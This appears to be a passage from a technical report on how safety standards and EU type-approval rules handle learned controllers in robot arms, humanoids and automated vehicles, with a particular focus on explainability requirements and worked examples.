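A scanner gives the same reading of a person's distance whether the gripper holds a sponge or a knife. If the integrator measured the distance from the gripper, a 20-centimetre knife blade pointing outwards would take up 20 of the 25 centimetres of margin. A pan of hot oil is worse, because the oil can keep moving after the arm has stopped, and a sudden stop may throw it out of the pan.

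Limiting the force doesn't solve the problem either, because pressure also depends on the contact area. A Class I robot can exert at most 50 newtons. If it presses on somebody's arm with that force through a flat pad of 10 square centimetres, the pressure is 5 newtons per square centimetre. If it presses with a blade whose edge is a tenth of a millimetre thick and touches the skin along 2 centimetres, the pressure is 2,500 newtons per square centimetre. ISO 10218 accounts for this by setting separate limits for force and pressure, and IBF Solutions notes that the pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces. An integrator can apply the pressure limits only after learning what the robot will hold.

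Part 2 defines an application to include its workpieces and task program, so ISO expects the integrator to know and assess the particular job the robot will do. In the introduction to Part 2, ISO notes that the same kind of application can carry different risks, for example when one robot handles a small hot bolt and another a large box of paper tissues. Neither part covers the hazards of loads such as molten metal or acid.

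This works for an arm that packs cups all year. But companies buy a robot foundation model, a large model trained on many tasks and often many robots, partly because a worker can give it a new job in a sentence. If the worker says "put the knives away", the robot introduces a hazard that the integrator may never have assessed, even though no safeguard has failed. The integrator could allow only listed objects, fit a gripper that cannot hold a knife, or set the safe distances for the most dangerous object in the building. Each measure gives up some of the flexibility or speed that made the model worth buying. A second network could instead recognise dangerous objects and increase the safe distance, but people's safety would then depend on a learned detector.

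### Robots that fall when the power is cut

Stopping is usually the safe response for a robot arm. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of Part 1 also requires an arm to hold a safe position if the power fails. A two-legged robot can't do this because it needs its motors to stay upright. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors may make the robot fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. A falling humanoid 1.7 metres tall could hit someone about 1.7 metres away, which is further than the separation distance calculated above.

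One possible remedy is to have the robot kneel or sit down before the power goes off. But the balance controller would then have to work during the emergency, so it would be part of the safety function. If that controller is a trained network, the maker has to justify it with the methods of TR 5469 or replace it with one that engineers can analyse.

Existing standards leave out mobile industrial robots that have to balance, such as humanoids. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO noted that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and that ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply to industrial sites. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety, including how robots cope with falls and hardware faults. Fewer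 deal with standards, which lag behind the technology.

The requirements of the new standard, ISO 25785-1, can still change. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft under review. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project that began in January 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard.

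The draft covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs, wheels or arms. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely, robots that people ride or wear, and any use outside industrial environments, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home. Part 2 will cover integrating these robots into applications.

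ISO says the draft addresses all significant hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse, but its public summary does not mention machine learning or explanations. According to Novanta, how to design safety systems for machines that can lose their balance is an open question. The working group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, partly to leave room for advances in AI-driven control. Under that approach, a manufacturer could use a learned balance controller if it could show that the outcome was safe.

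China has moved faster and focuses on performance instead. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend that a robot move at no more than 0.5 m/s near people. Most of the other published figures are minimum levels of performance: the robot must update its record of its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second, and one arm must succeed in at least 90 per cent of attempts to grasp a rigid object. A tester can check these figures without understanding the policy. But a robot that fails one grasp in ten would still pass, so the grasping test is a poor guarantee of safety when the robot handles something dangerous, such as a pan of hot oil.

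Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on a draft government plan to write these additional standards by 2028. They would cover subjects such as safety governance and ways to grade what a robot can do.

### What factories want beyond safeguards

Safeguards can protect people even when a robot sorts parts incorrectly, so passing ISO 10218 does not make a learned controller useful in a factory. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), two of whom work at the manufacturer Siemens, examined how ready these models are for industry. They read 125 publications on industrial robotics, grouped the recurring demands into eleven themes and turned these into 149 criteria. The themes include safety and compliance, reliability, precision, real-time performance, cost, and "explainability and trust".

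Explainability serves a different purpose here than in a safety standard. The publications that Kube and colleagues reviewed call for understandable accounts of a robot's behaviour and status, and interfaces that present them well, so that workers accept the robot and can supervise it. One attributes the limited use of AI perception in risky settings to the difficulty of understanding and trusting its outputs. Another warns that fear of failure can make people who work beside robots less productive. These explanations are mostly for the operator, for whom a plausible message may be enough, but an engineer who wants to stop the arm from using the wrong bin again needs the real cause.

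Kube and colleagues scored 324 models that can control a robot handling objects. They used a large language model to help judge each model against every criterion, a total of 48,276 decisions, and checked the method against expert judgements. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. They tended to do well on one or two themes and poorly on the rest. The scoring was deliberately conservative, so some low marks may reflect missing information in developers' publications rather than limits of the models.

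Kube and colleagues conclude that progress depends more on building safety, real-time control and reliable perception into systems that people can audit than on benchmark scores. They also point out that safeguards which stop a robot too readily reduce its output, as happened in the simulation by Parma and colleagues. A factory therefore has a financial reason to want a policy that rarely triggers the scanner, even though ISO 10218 does not require such a policy.

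## Road-vehicle standards: ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

A car cannot rely on the safeguards that protect people from a factory robot arm. It passes within a metre or two of pedestrians, so a minimum separation distance would prevent it from driving in a city, and an emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash. If a neural network detects pedestrians or plans the path, part of the safety argument must cover that network.

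Carmakers build this argument on three ISO documents. Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian at dusk. ISO 26262 applies if a loose connector cut off the camera. ISO 21448 applies if the camera and software worked as built but could not pick out a dark coat against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI component, where engineers might find that the training data contained hardly any pedestrians at dusk. All three are voluntary, but vehicle approval authorities may accept them as evidence.

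### Faults, and systems that are not good enough

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars and replaces its four levels with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least strict, to D. Engineers give each hazardous event three ratings. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive. Exposure (E1 to E4) is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure matters. The controllability rating (C1 to C3) is higher when the harm is harder to avoid.

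*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's table, which is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower total is rated "QM" (quality management) and needs no safety integrity level.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how a QM rating can be misleading, using the example of a hands-off driving feature meant only for motorways. The perception software mistakes a similar road beside a motorway for the motorway itself, the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. They rate this S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, which makes it QM. They justify the rating by arguing that the driver is responsible for using the feature only on suitable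 roads, but they also point out that drivers may not know which roads are suitable.

ISO 21448, which covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), requires a further risk assessment of the same event because the event's severity and controllability ratings are both above zero. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) summarises the standard's model of how harm arises without a fault. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in a component, and the component's wrong output contributes to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. Here, the triggering condition is the parallel road, and the insufficiency is that the software cannot tell the two roads apart.

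Abbaspour and colleagues then derive requirements for the perception software. It must judge correctly at least 99 per cent of the time whether the car is on a suitable road, with no more than one false judgement in ten hours. An assessor could see, without knowing anything about the network, that these two limits allow very different numbers of errors. The software must produce a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score counts as a judgement, an error rate of 1 per cent would allow 1,800 false ones.

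ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors or extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI. It focuses on machine learning but can apply to any AI method and any safety-related vehicle function. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), a trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while a conventional program that prepares its input stays under ISO 26262, even if both belong to the same AI system.

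Their example is a network that estimates the charge in a car battery. A simpler monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output before the battery overheats. As with the scanner and the robot arm, this works because a few measurements are enough to detect the danger. If the monitor cannot catch every dangerous failure, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network.

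ISO leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this arrangement because it assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper finds that the existing standards do not provide this breakdown for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. An end-to-end model probably makes the problem worse, since it may have no separate parts to which engineers can assign error rates.

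### A safety argument for a stop-sign detector

Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project has to make its own assurance argument, because ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements on what to build or measure. A widely used template for such arguments is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a standard argument with their own evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the full process.

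AMLAS uses "shall" for its required steps, but the document is guidance and isn't binding by itself. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports its use in the automotive, healthcare and aerospace sectors. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the AMLAS safety requirements for a model always concern performance and robustness. Engineers therefore have to show how often and under which conditions the model is right, but they don't have to explain why.

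Richard Hawkins, the lead author of AMLAS, has also written a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 for BSI. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, takes a network that finds stop signs in camera images and builds the argument in these steps:

1. The network must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. It must also avoid reporting a sign that isn't there in more than 99 per cent of frames.
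2. Engineers combine these targets into one score, mean average precision, which reflects missed signs, false signs and badly placed ones. The score must be at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction.
3. They collect about 52,000 images from German roads and remove signs that British roads do not have. A count shows too few images with heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones.
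4. They train many candidate models, choose the one with the best balance between missed and false signs, and record their reasons in a development log.
5. People who did not work on the model assemble a separate set of test images. The chosen model keeps its score above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale.

The per-frame targets are less strict than they appear. At 30 frames a second, an error rate of 1 per cent would produce a false stop sign roughly every three seconds. A later component combines the frames before the car acts, so much of the safety depends on that component and on whether errors in successive frames are independent. They often aren't, because conditions such as fog persist from one frame to the next.

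The example contains no explanation method. The development log records the reasons for the engineers' choices, which is the design account, one of the five meanings of explainability, and the tests show where the model fails. However, Hawkins notes that the example does not address every requirement. The example also has no chapter on the safety analysis of AI systems, the part of ISO/PAS 8800 that comes closest to requiring an explanation of errors.

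AMLAS and the stop-sign example also suit perception better than control. AMLAS focuses on models that engineers train on labelled examples before use, especially classifiers. Hawkins and colleagues say only that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, "may also benefit". Ladkin's point about feedback also applies to networks that steer a car.

### Where explanations enter ISO/PAS 8800

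The word "explainability" appears mainly in Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800, which discusses safety-related properties of AI systems. ISO marks all the annexes as informative, so a manufacturer can claim conformity without following them. According to Ansys, a company that sells engineering software, clause 9 of the main text requires engineers to consider explainability, robustness and other properties "to determine their applicability" when they derive requirements. A carmaker could apparently consider explainability and decide that it doesn't apply.

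The closest thing to a binding demand for explanation does not use the word. Clause 6.7 sets out a cause-and-effect chain that extends the one in ISO 21448. For the stop-sign detector, it might run:

- Triggering condition: fog covers a sign that a branch partly hides.
- Functional insufficiency: the network cannot separate such a sign from the background, perhaps because it saw few examples in training.
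- AI error: the network reports no sign.
- Propagation: the planning software receives no reason to stop.
- Hazardous behaviour: the car drives into the junction.

Clause 13.3 then requires a safety analysis that identifies the AI errors, faults and insufficiencies in such chains. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the analysis must also examine their underlying causes and must support measures against them.

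| Part of ISO/PAS 8800 | Content | Force for a maker that claims conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 6.7 | The chain from triggering condition to AI error and beyond | Defines concepts that the requirements use |
| Clause 13.3 | A safety analysis that identifies AI errors, faults and insufficiencies | Binding |
| Clause 13.4.3 | Techniques for that analysis, including causal Bayesian networks | A list to choose from |
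| Annex D | Explainability and other safety-related properties | Informative |
| Annex G | Measures for designing and training AI systems | Informative |

In Annex G of an August 2024 draft, ISO listed "attention or saliency maps", which mark the pixels that most influenced the output, alongside measures such as adding training data.

One of the binding requirements that Hawkins reproduces limits how far anyone must look inside a network. Engineers must analyse the AI system's outputs, but they have to analyse its architectural elements only "where reasonably practicable". A manufacturer could argue that this is not practicable for a large network. Skoglund and colleagues would probably support that argument, since they consider an AI model largely opaque and say that engineers cannot inspect it to determine whether it meets its safety requirements. They list explainability techniques as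 one of seven kinds of test that can help, along with statistical testing and added noise.

### Nineteen criteria and six explanation methods

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, read the standards as considerably more demanding. All four work at NVIDIA, which also developed the driving model and the data they test. They argue that engineers choose explanation methods by popularity, and that the popular methods produce the wrong kind of output. The standard describes a chain, but SHAP, the method that appears most often in a survey of 84 papers on explainable driving, produces a ranked list.

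SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features that went into it. Suppose a model predicts how far a car's planned path will shift when conditions change. In this invented example, the prediction is 2 metres by default, 6 given only that the image is too bright, 4 given only that the car is slow, and 12 given both. Brightness adds 4 metres when considered first (6 − 2) and 8 when considered second (12 − 4), so SHAP assigns it the average, 6 metres. Low speed adds 2 metres when considered first and 6 when considered second, so it gets 4. Together, the two features account for the 10 metres above the default. SHAP ranks brightness first but does not show how brightness leads to a bad path.

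Priyadershi and colleagues base their argument on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of three kinds of question. Association concerns what tends to occur together. Intervention concerns what would happen if somebody changed one thing, a change Pearl writes as do(X = x). Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, a car might miss more signs when its fog lamps are on, which is an association. Fog causes both, so switching the lamps off would not help.

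They derive 19 criteria for evidence from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, and group them into seven stages of a system's life: hazard identification (four criteria), safety requirements (two), data management (three), model development (one), verification (two), monitoring in use (three) and incident investigation (four). The criteria for hazard identification are a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour, a measured effect size, control for confounders such as the fog in the lamp example, and a list of triggering conditions.

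They then score six methods on whether the type of output could satisfy each criterion, however well or badly anyone applies the method.

| Method | Output | Satisfies | Partly | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Variables joined by arrows, with equations for what happens if one changes | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | A cause, reached by following effects back | 9 | 7 | 3 |
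| Counterfactual explanation | A changed input that would have changed the output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | A ranked list of features | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | Short text giving an action, its target and a reason | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| GradCAM | A heat map over the image | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The driving model itself writes the chain-of-causation trace along with its planned path. Priyadershi and colleagues place the trace at the level of association, despite its name, because the text is not based on a graph and describes only one situation at a time.

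To compare stages, they give two points for a criterion that a method satisfies, one for a partial match and none for a failure. They subtract the best score among the four non-causal methods from the best score among the two causal ones and divide by the maximum:

gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / (2 × number of criteria)

Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum score is 8. The structural causal model scores 8 and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, scores 3. The gap is (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5 per cent. Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary at any stage where the gap is at least 30 per cent. Data management and incident investigation also meet this threshold, with gaps of 50 per cent each. At the other four stages, non-causal methods do as well as causal methods or better.

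These results would hold if any single score changed by one step. If the causal model only partly satisfied one criterion for hazard identification, the gap would still be 50 per cent. But Priyadershi and colleagues did the scoring themselves. They plan to have two or three outside raters repeat it and promise to downgrade any verdict that the raters contest.

### The pilot on 1,996 driving clips

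A causal model with every arrow wrong would score the same, because the scores depend only on the type of output. The pilot gives some idea of how good the content is. Priyadershi and colleagues took 1,996 clips of real driving and applied seven disturbances at several strengths: brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, rain, motion blur and a partly blocked sensor. Including the undisturbed clips, this gave 79,840 runs of one NVIDIA driving model. They measured how far the planned path shifted and tried three of the six explanation methods on the results, repeating the analysis with ten different train-test splits of the clips.

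SHAP did poorly. It explained a separate statistical model that predicted the shift, and this model accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation on test clips. The feature it ranked highest was a general score for the strength of the disturbance, and an engineer can't tell from that score whether to worry about fog or glare.

The structural causal model produced arrows, as the scoring had predicted, but too few. At the strictest statistical setting, it connected brightness, darkness and noise to the shift in all ten splits but never connected the other four disturbances. A looser setting added fog. No setting connected rain, motion blur or the blocked sensor, although a plain comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips found an effect for all seven disturbances. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the missing arrows to a statistical test that was too weak for such data. Missing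 arrows are dangerous in a safety analysis because an engineer who trusted the diagram might drop rain from the list of triggering conditions.

They also tested whether a learned method could infer a failure's cause from the signals after it. It was right 30.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than always guessing the most common answer (30.8 per cent). Incident investigation is one of the three stages where they consider causal methods necessary. The method they recommend has the right form for that stage, but an investigator couldn't currently use it to find out what went wrong.

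In one run, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal, the image was too bright, and the planned path shifted by about 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model's learned diagnosis identified a symptom further down the chain. The written reasoning did not change, but Priyadershi and colleagues had selected the case partly for that reason, so it is not evidence about reasoning text in general. Among the 19,461 disturbed runs with the largest shifts, some part of the text changed in 48.4 per cent, so a monitor that checked only the text would have missed about half of them. These results do not show whether the text reflects the computation behind the path.

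### What "cause" has to mean

The conclusion that causal methods are necessary depends on reading "cause" in the standard in Pearl's sense. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this reading over the ordinary engineering sense, in which a causal analysis is a "well-reasoned account", and that other readings would not favour any method as clearly. Changing one score at a time does not test this choice, because another reading would change several criteria at once. They count five of the 19 criteria as interpretations that go beyond the wording of the clauses, including two of the four for hazard identification and two of the three for data management.

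A good argument for the strict reading is that engineers look for causes so that they can address them, and every countermeasure is an intervention. If a detector fails in fog because water has collected on the lens, adding foggy images to the training data may achieve little. ISO also uses the phrase "causal model" in its introduction and derives risk reduction measures from that model. Manufacturers have to argue that these measures are effective, and an association alone doesn't support that argument.

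But the techniques engineers normally use for this work suggest the looser reading. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis, and several similar methods, including Bayesian networks. In a fault tree, engineers start from an accident and work backwards through its possible causes, using their knowledge of the system. Abbaspour and colleagues did much the same for the hands-off feature and traced the collision to a possible learning problem. For software that plans a vehicle's path, *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) lists methods suggested in ISO 21448, such as analysing requirements, boundary values, system architecture and field experience.

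"Root cause" has a similarly practical meaning in this literature, one that doesn't require Pearl's mathematics. Skoglund and colleagues write that the root cause of an AI error may lie in the requirements, the data or the model's design. Hawkins's engineers found a weakness in their data by counting images of heavy rain.

Priyadershi and colleagues compare explanation methods only with one another and leave out fault trees, which have the causal direction that SHAP lacks. Their study gives a manufacturer good reason not to submit a SHAP ranking or a heat map as its whole causal analysis. It does not show that the manufacturer needs a structural causal model, because a fault tree backed by tests could supply the causal chain, and clause 13.3 more plausibly calls for that kind of analysis.

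Even under the strict reading, a manufacturer might meet much of the requirement with ordinary experiments. In the pilot, the researchers added fog or rain to the same clips, so comparing the results with those from the undisturbed clips is arguably an intervention in Pearl's sense. Priyadershi and colleagues treat this comparison as a useful screening tool rather than as causal evidence, yet it measured effects that their causal model missed. The comparison doesn't show how the fog led to the bad path. In a car with separate perception and planning software, engineers can inspect the output of each part to see where the error began. An end-to-end model may have no intermediate outputs to inspect, and the standard would push a manufacturer towards interpreting the network itself only in that case.

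ISO may settle the meaning of "cause" in the next version of ISO/PAS 8800. The current document is a Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full International Standard, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) is to define the terms and concepts for a new ISO 8800 series, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is to set general requirements for all AI methods. Later parts are to cover particular methods, such as machine learning. Both projects are at an early stage, so for some years carmakers and their assessors will have to agree on the meaning of "cause" case by case.

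## The EU type-approval rules for driverless vehicles

In the European Union, a company that wants to sell driverless vehicles must first convince an approval authority that they are safe. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the evidence the authority needs. Many of the regulation's documentation requirements oblige the manufacturer to explain the automated driving system, but the manufacturer can meet most of them without anyone being able to interpret the system's neural network.

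The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles in three uses: trips within a predefined area, trips on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. It therefore covers a robotaxi that stays within one city, but not a private car that drives itself anywhere. For most uses, manufacturers can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for the removal of this limit for valet parking at speeds up to 30 km/h. It also brought some definitions closer to the evolving UN rules, which the EU is expected to adopt, but did not change the duties to explain.

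### What the maker has to explain

The manufacturer's documentation has three parts. A short information document becomes part of the approval, and a fuller package goes to the authority. The manufacturer can keep the third part, which contains the hazard analysis and other confidential material, but the authority may inspect it, for example at the manufacturer's engineering site.

The main duties are in Part 2 of Annex III:

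| Point | What the maker must provide | A possible answer for an end-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | An explanation of the system's functions, control strategies and safety concept | How the vehicle behaves in rain, near people or after a failure |
| 3.3.1 | A list of all input variables, their working ranges and how each affects behaviour | Test results, with difficulties described below |
| 3.4.1 | A diagram that includes a "characterisation of decision-making" | One box between the cameras and the steering |
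| 3.5.2 | The outline software architecture, the design methods, and evidence of how the maker arrived at the system's logic | The training data, the training objective and the tests used to choose a model |
| 3.5.3 | An explanation of the design provisions for safety | A separate emergency brake or another backup |

Two definitions make these duties easier to meet. A "control strategy" is a way of keeping the vehicle safe under particular conditions, such as lowering its top speed in bad weather, so a maker can explain it by describing what the vehicle does. A "unit" is the smallest part of the system that the assessors consider, and they treat it as a single entity. A maker could argue that its whole network is one unit, and then the duty to outline each unit's function would cover only the network's inputs and outputs.

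Point 3.5.2 requires evidence of "the means by which they determined the realisation of the ADS logic". When engineers train a network instead of writing the rules themselves, they choose the data and the objective, and the training produces the logic. A truthful account of the training therefore explains where the logic came from but not what it is. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the voluntary guidance from the Commission's research centre, only repeats the requirement in its entry on this point, so the manufacturer and the approval authority have to agree on how much detail about the data is enough.

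The documentation duties explicitly mention learning only once, in point 3.3, which requires manufacturers to document the data processing "if continuous learning algorithms are implemented". This seems to mean systems that keep learning, so the duty would probably not apply to a network that engineers train once and then freeze.

### Listing the input variables of two vans

Suppose a maker seeks approval for a driverless van that carries passengers around one city at up to 50 km/h. The figures in this example are invented. The first version is modular: a trained detector turns camera and laser-scanner data into a list of objects, and a programmed planner uses the list to steer and brake. The planner brakes for a pedestrian in the van's path when the distance falls below

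d = vT + v²/2a + m

where v is the van's speed, T a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² and m a margin of 5 metres. At 50 km/h the distance is 36 metres, and at 30 km/h it is 18 metres. Under point 3.3.1, the maker might write:

| Variable | Working range | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The van's speed | 0–50 km/h | A higher speed makes the planner brake earlier, as the formula gives |
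| Distance to a pedestrian in the path | 0–100 m | The planner brakes when the distance falls below d |
| Rainfall | 0–10 mm an hour | Above 4 mm, the planner limits the speed to 30 km/h; above 10 mm, it stops the van in a safe place |
| Camera image | 5–100,000 lux | The detector uses the image to find and classify objects |

The first three rows are as informative as the clause seems to require. An assessor can find each rule in the code and work out that the van should brake at 26 metres when travelling at 40 km/h. The camera row is less informative, because the maker can describe the detector's output but not how the pixels lead to it. The pedestrian row depends on the same detector, so if the detector misses the pedestrian, the planner has no distance to put into the formula.

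In the second version, one network takes images from eight cameras and the van's speed and route, and produces the planned path. The maker now has to decide what counts as a variable.

The maker could list every pixel value with its working range of 0 to 255. Eight cameras with 1,280 × 960 pixels and three colours supply about 29.5 million values at a time. But if the network computes an output y = f(x₁, …, xₙ) from these values, the effect of a small change in one value is ∂y/∂xᵢ, which generally depends on all the others. A brighter patch might be a headlight in one image and a white wall in another. The maker could calculate all 29.5 million effects for one frame, but they would no longer hold for the next.

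The maker could list the van's eight cameras and what each one affects. A statement such as "The front camera affects steering, speed and braking" would be true but would give the type-approval authority almost no useful information. It would be better to blank out each camera in recorded drives and measure the change in the planned path. The maker might then report that without the left rear camera, the path moved by more than half a metre in 12 per cent of lane changes, but in less than 1 per cent of other situations. That would help an assessor see where the van depends on the camera. It is weaker evidence of how the camera affects ordinary driving, because the network may be reacting to the unusual black image itself.

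The authority would probably prefer a description in terms of pedestrians, rain and traffic lights, but none of these is an input to the network. The maker can report that in 5,000 simulated crossings at 50 km/h in dry daylight, the van started braking 38 to 61 metres from the pedestrian and always stopped in time. It cannot truthfully write that the van brakes at 36 metres, because nobody has set such a threshold. Engineers would also have to move the pedestrian while keeping the rest of the scene the same, because the van might be braking for the zebra crossing instead.

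Even careful experiments of this kind leave some combinations of conditions untested. A van that copes with rain and with low sun separately may still fail when it meets both. With 20 conditions at five levels each, engineers can vary one condition at a time with about 100 settings, but testing every combination would take 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion.

The clause is hard to apply because "how each variable affects the ADS behaviour" implies that each variable has a separate effect that somebody can state. But the clause concerns behaviour rather than computation, and Ciuffo and colleagues want the functions described only "on a high level". An authority could reasonably accept the eight camera rows if the maker added thorough test results.

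The same guidance calls for an explanation of how the system handles contradictory information. For the modular van, the maker can cite a rule, such as braking if the laser scanner detects an obstacle that the camera does not, but for the end-to-end van it can only report what happened when testers supplied conflicting images. The guidance also allows a more general description of units that another company developed. A carmaker that buys its network might therefore have to disclose less about it than one that trains its own, although the buyer probably understands the network less well.

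### What the authority checks

Under point 3.5.5.4, the authority makes spot checks to establish that the argument for the safety concept is "understandable and logical" and that the manufacturer has implemented it. No clause requires the model itself to be understandable.

For the end-to-end van, the safety argument might rely on a separate radar brake, as the kitchen arm's safety case relied on its scanner. An assessor can follow that argument without knowing how the network finds pedestrians. But if the argument relies on the network slowing down near schools, she has to test this behaviour on the road or trust the maker's results.

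The authority also examines the hazard analysis, which must work both from hazards to the design and from the design to hazards. The maker may use fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis or a similar method. The analysis must cover, among other subjects, misreadings of the surroundings and the "decision making process" behind the driving. This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring an explanation of how a network decides. But the clause does not specify how deep the analysis must go, so a fault tree with a box labelled "network plans an unsafe path" might formally satisfy it, though a demanding assessor could ask what would cause the network to plan such a path.

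*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), an addendum to the earlier guidance, describes the authority's task as judging whether the evidence is correct and complete. The authority checks how well the manufacturer's tests cover the relevant situations and checks a sample of the evidence, partly by running its own tests. Simulation can support these tests but cannot replace the required physical tests on tracks and roads.

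Many of the required tests have numerical limits. For example, the van must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, even when the van is travelling at 60 km/h. If another car cuts in, the van must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

v/2β + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β the van's maximum braking, ρ the delay before it brakes and τ the time it needs to reach full braking. With the regulation's values of 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds, a difference of 60 km/h gives 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. If passengers are standing or have no seat belts, the regulation assumes gentler braking and the limit rises to 3.63 seconds. The duty applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

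Testers can apply this formula to any controller, as they can the separation distance for robot arms. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, which makes it harder for a maker to tune a network to the test. The tests must also confirm that the vehicle does not show "unpredictable behaviour".

The test results must then match the maker's description of the vehicle, including its control strategies. If the maker has written that the van starts braking 38 to 61 metres from a pedestrian, but on the track it starts braking at 25 metres, the authority has grounds to object. A match shows that the description predicts the van's behaviour, but not that it gives the true reason for that behaviour.

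Fault injection, in which testers simulate a failure inside a unit and watch how the rest of the system reacts, can check more of a modular system than of an end-to-end one. In the modular van, testers can delete a pedestrian from the detector's list and see whether a backup stops the van. The end-to-end van may have no such list. Testers can still disconnect a camera or freeze the planned path, but this checks the equipment around the network. They learn little about mistakes the network makes when nothing has failed, such as misreading a pedestrian against a low sun. To find those mistakes, the authority has to rely on the driving tests, which must include critical cases such as objects that are difficult to detect.

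Assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and able to make the link to cybersecurity. The regulation does not specify a qualification in machine learning. It requires the "technical and administrative knowledge necessary", but authorities could differ on whether this includes machine learning. The 2026 amendment did not add ISO/PAS 8800 to the standards assessors must know. The EU's AI Act does not directly fill this gap either, because it leaves AI in vehicles largely to type-approval law.

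### No more risk than a human driver

The maker must show that the system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Suppose that over a certain distance, human-driven vans injure ten people while following traffic and two cyclists while turning right. Driverless vans that injured three people while following traffic and four cyclists while turning right would cut the total from 12 to 7, but they would fail the scenario test on right turns. This test is valuable for learned controllers because good average performance can hide a weakness in one kind of situation. The test is less strict if the maker defines scenarios broadly, since a category such as "all junctions" could hide the increase in cyclist injuries. The regulation limits this freedom somewhat with a minimum set of scenarios.

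The European Commission suggests in a footnote a possible overall target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may choose another measure if they can justify it. At the suggested rate, a fleet of 1,500 vans, each running ten hours a day, would cause about one death every 22 months. The manufacturer would need roughly 30 million hours without a death to support that rate at 95 per cent confidence. The fleet would take five and a half years to run that many hours, so the manufacturer cannot collect this evidence before approval.

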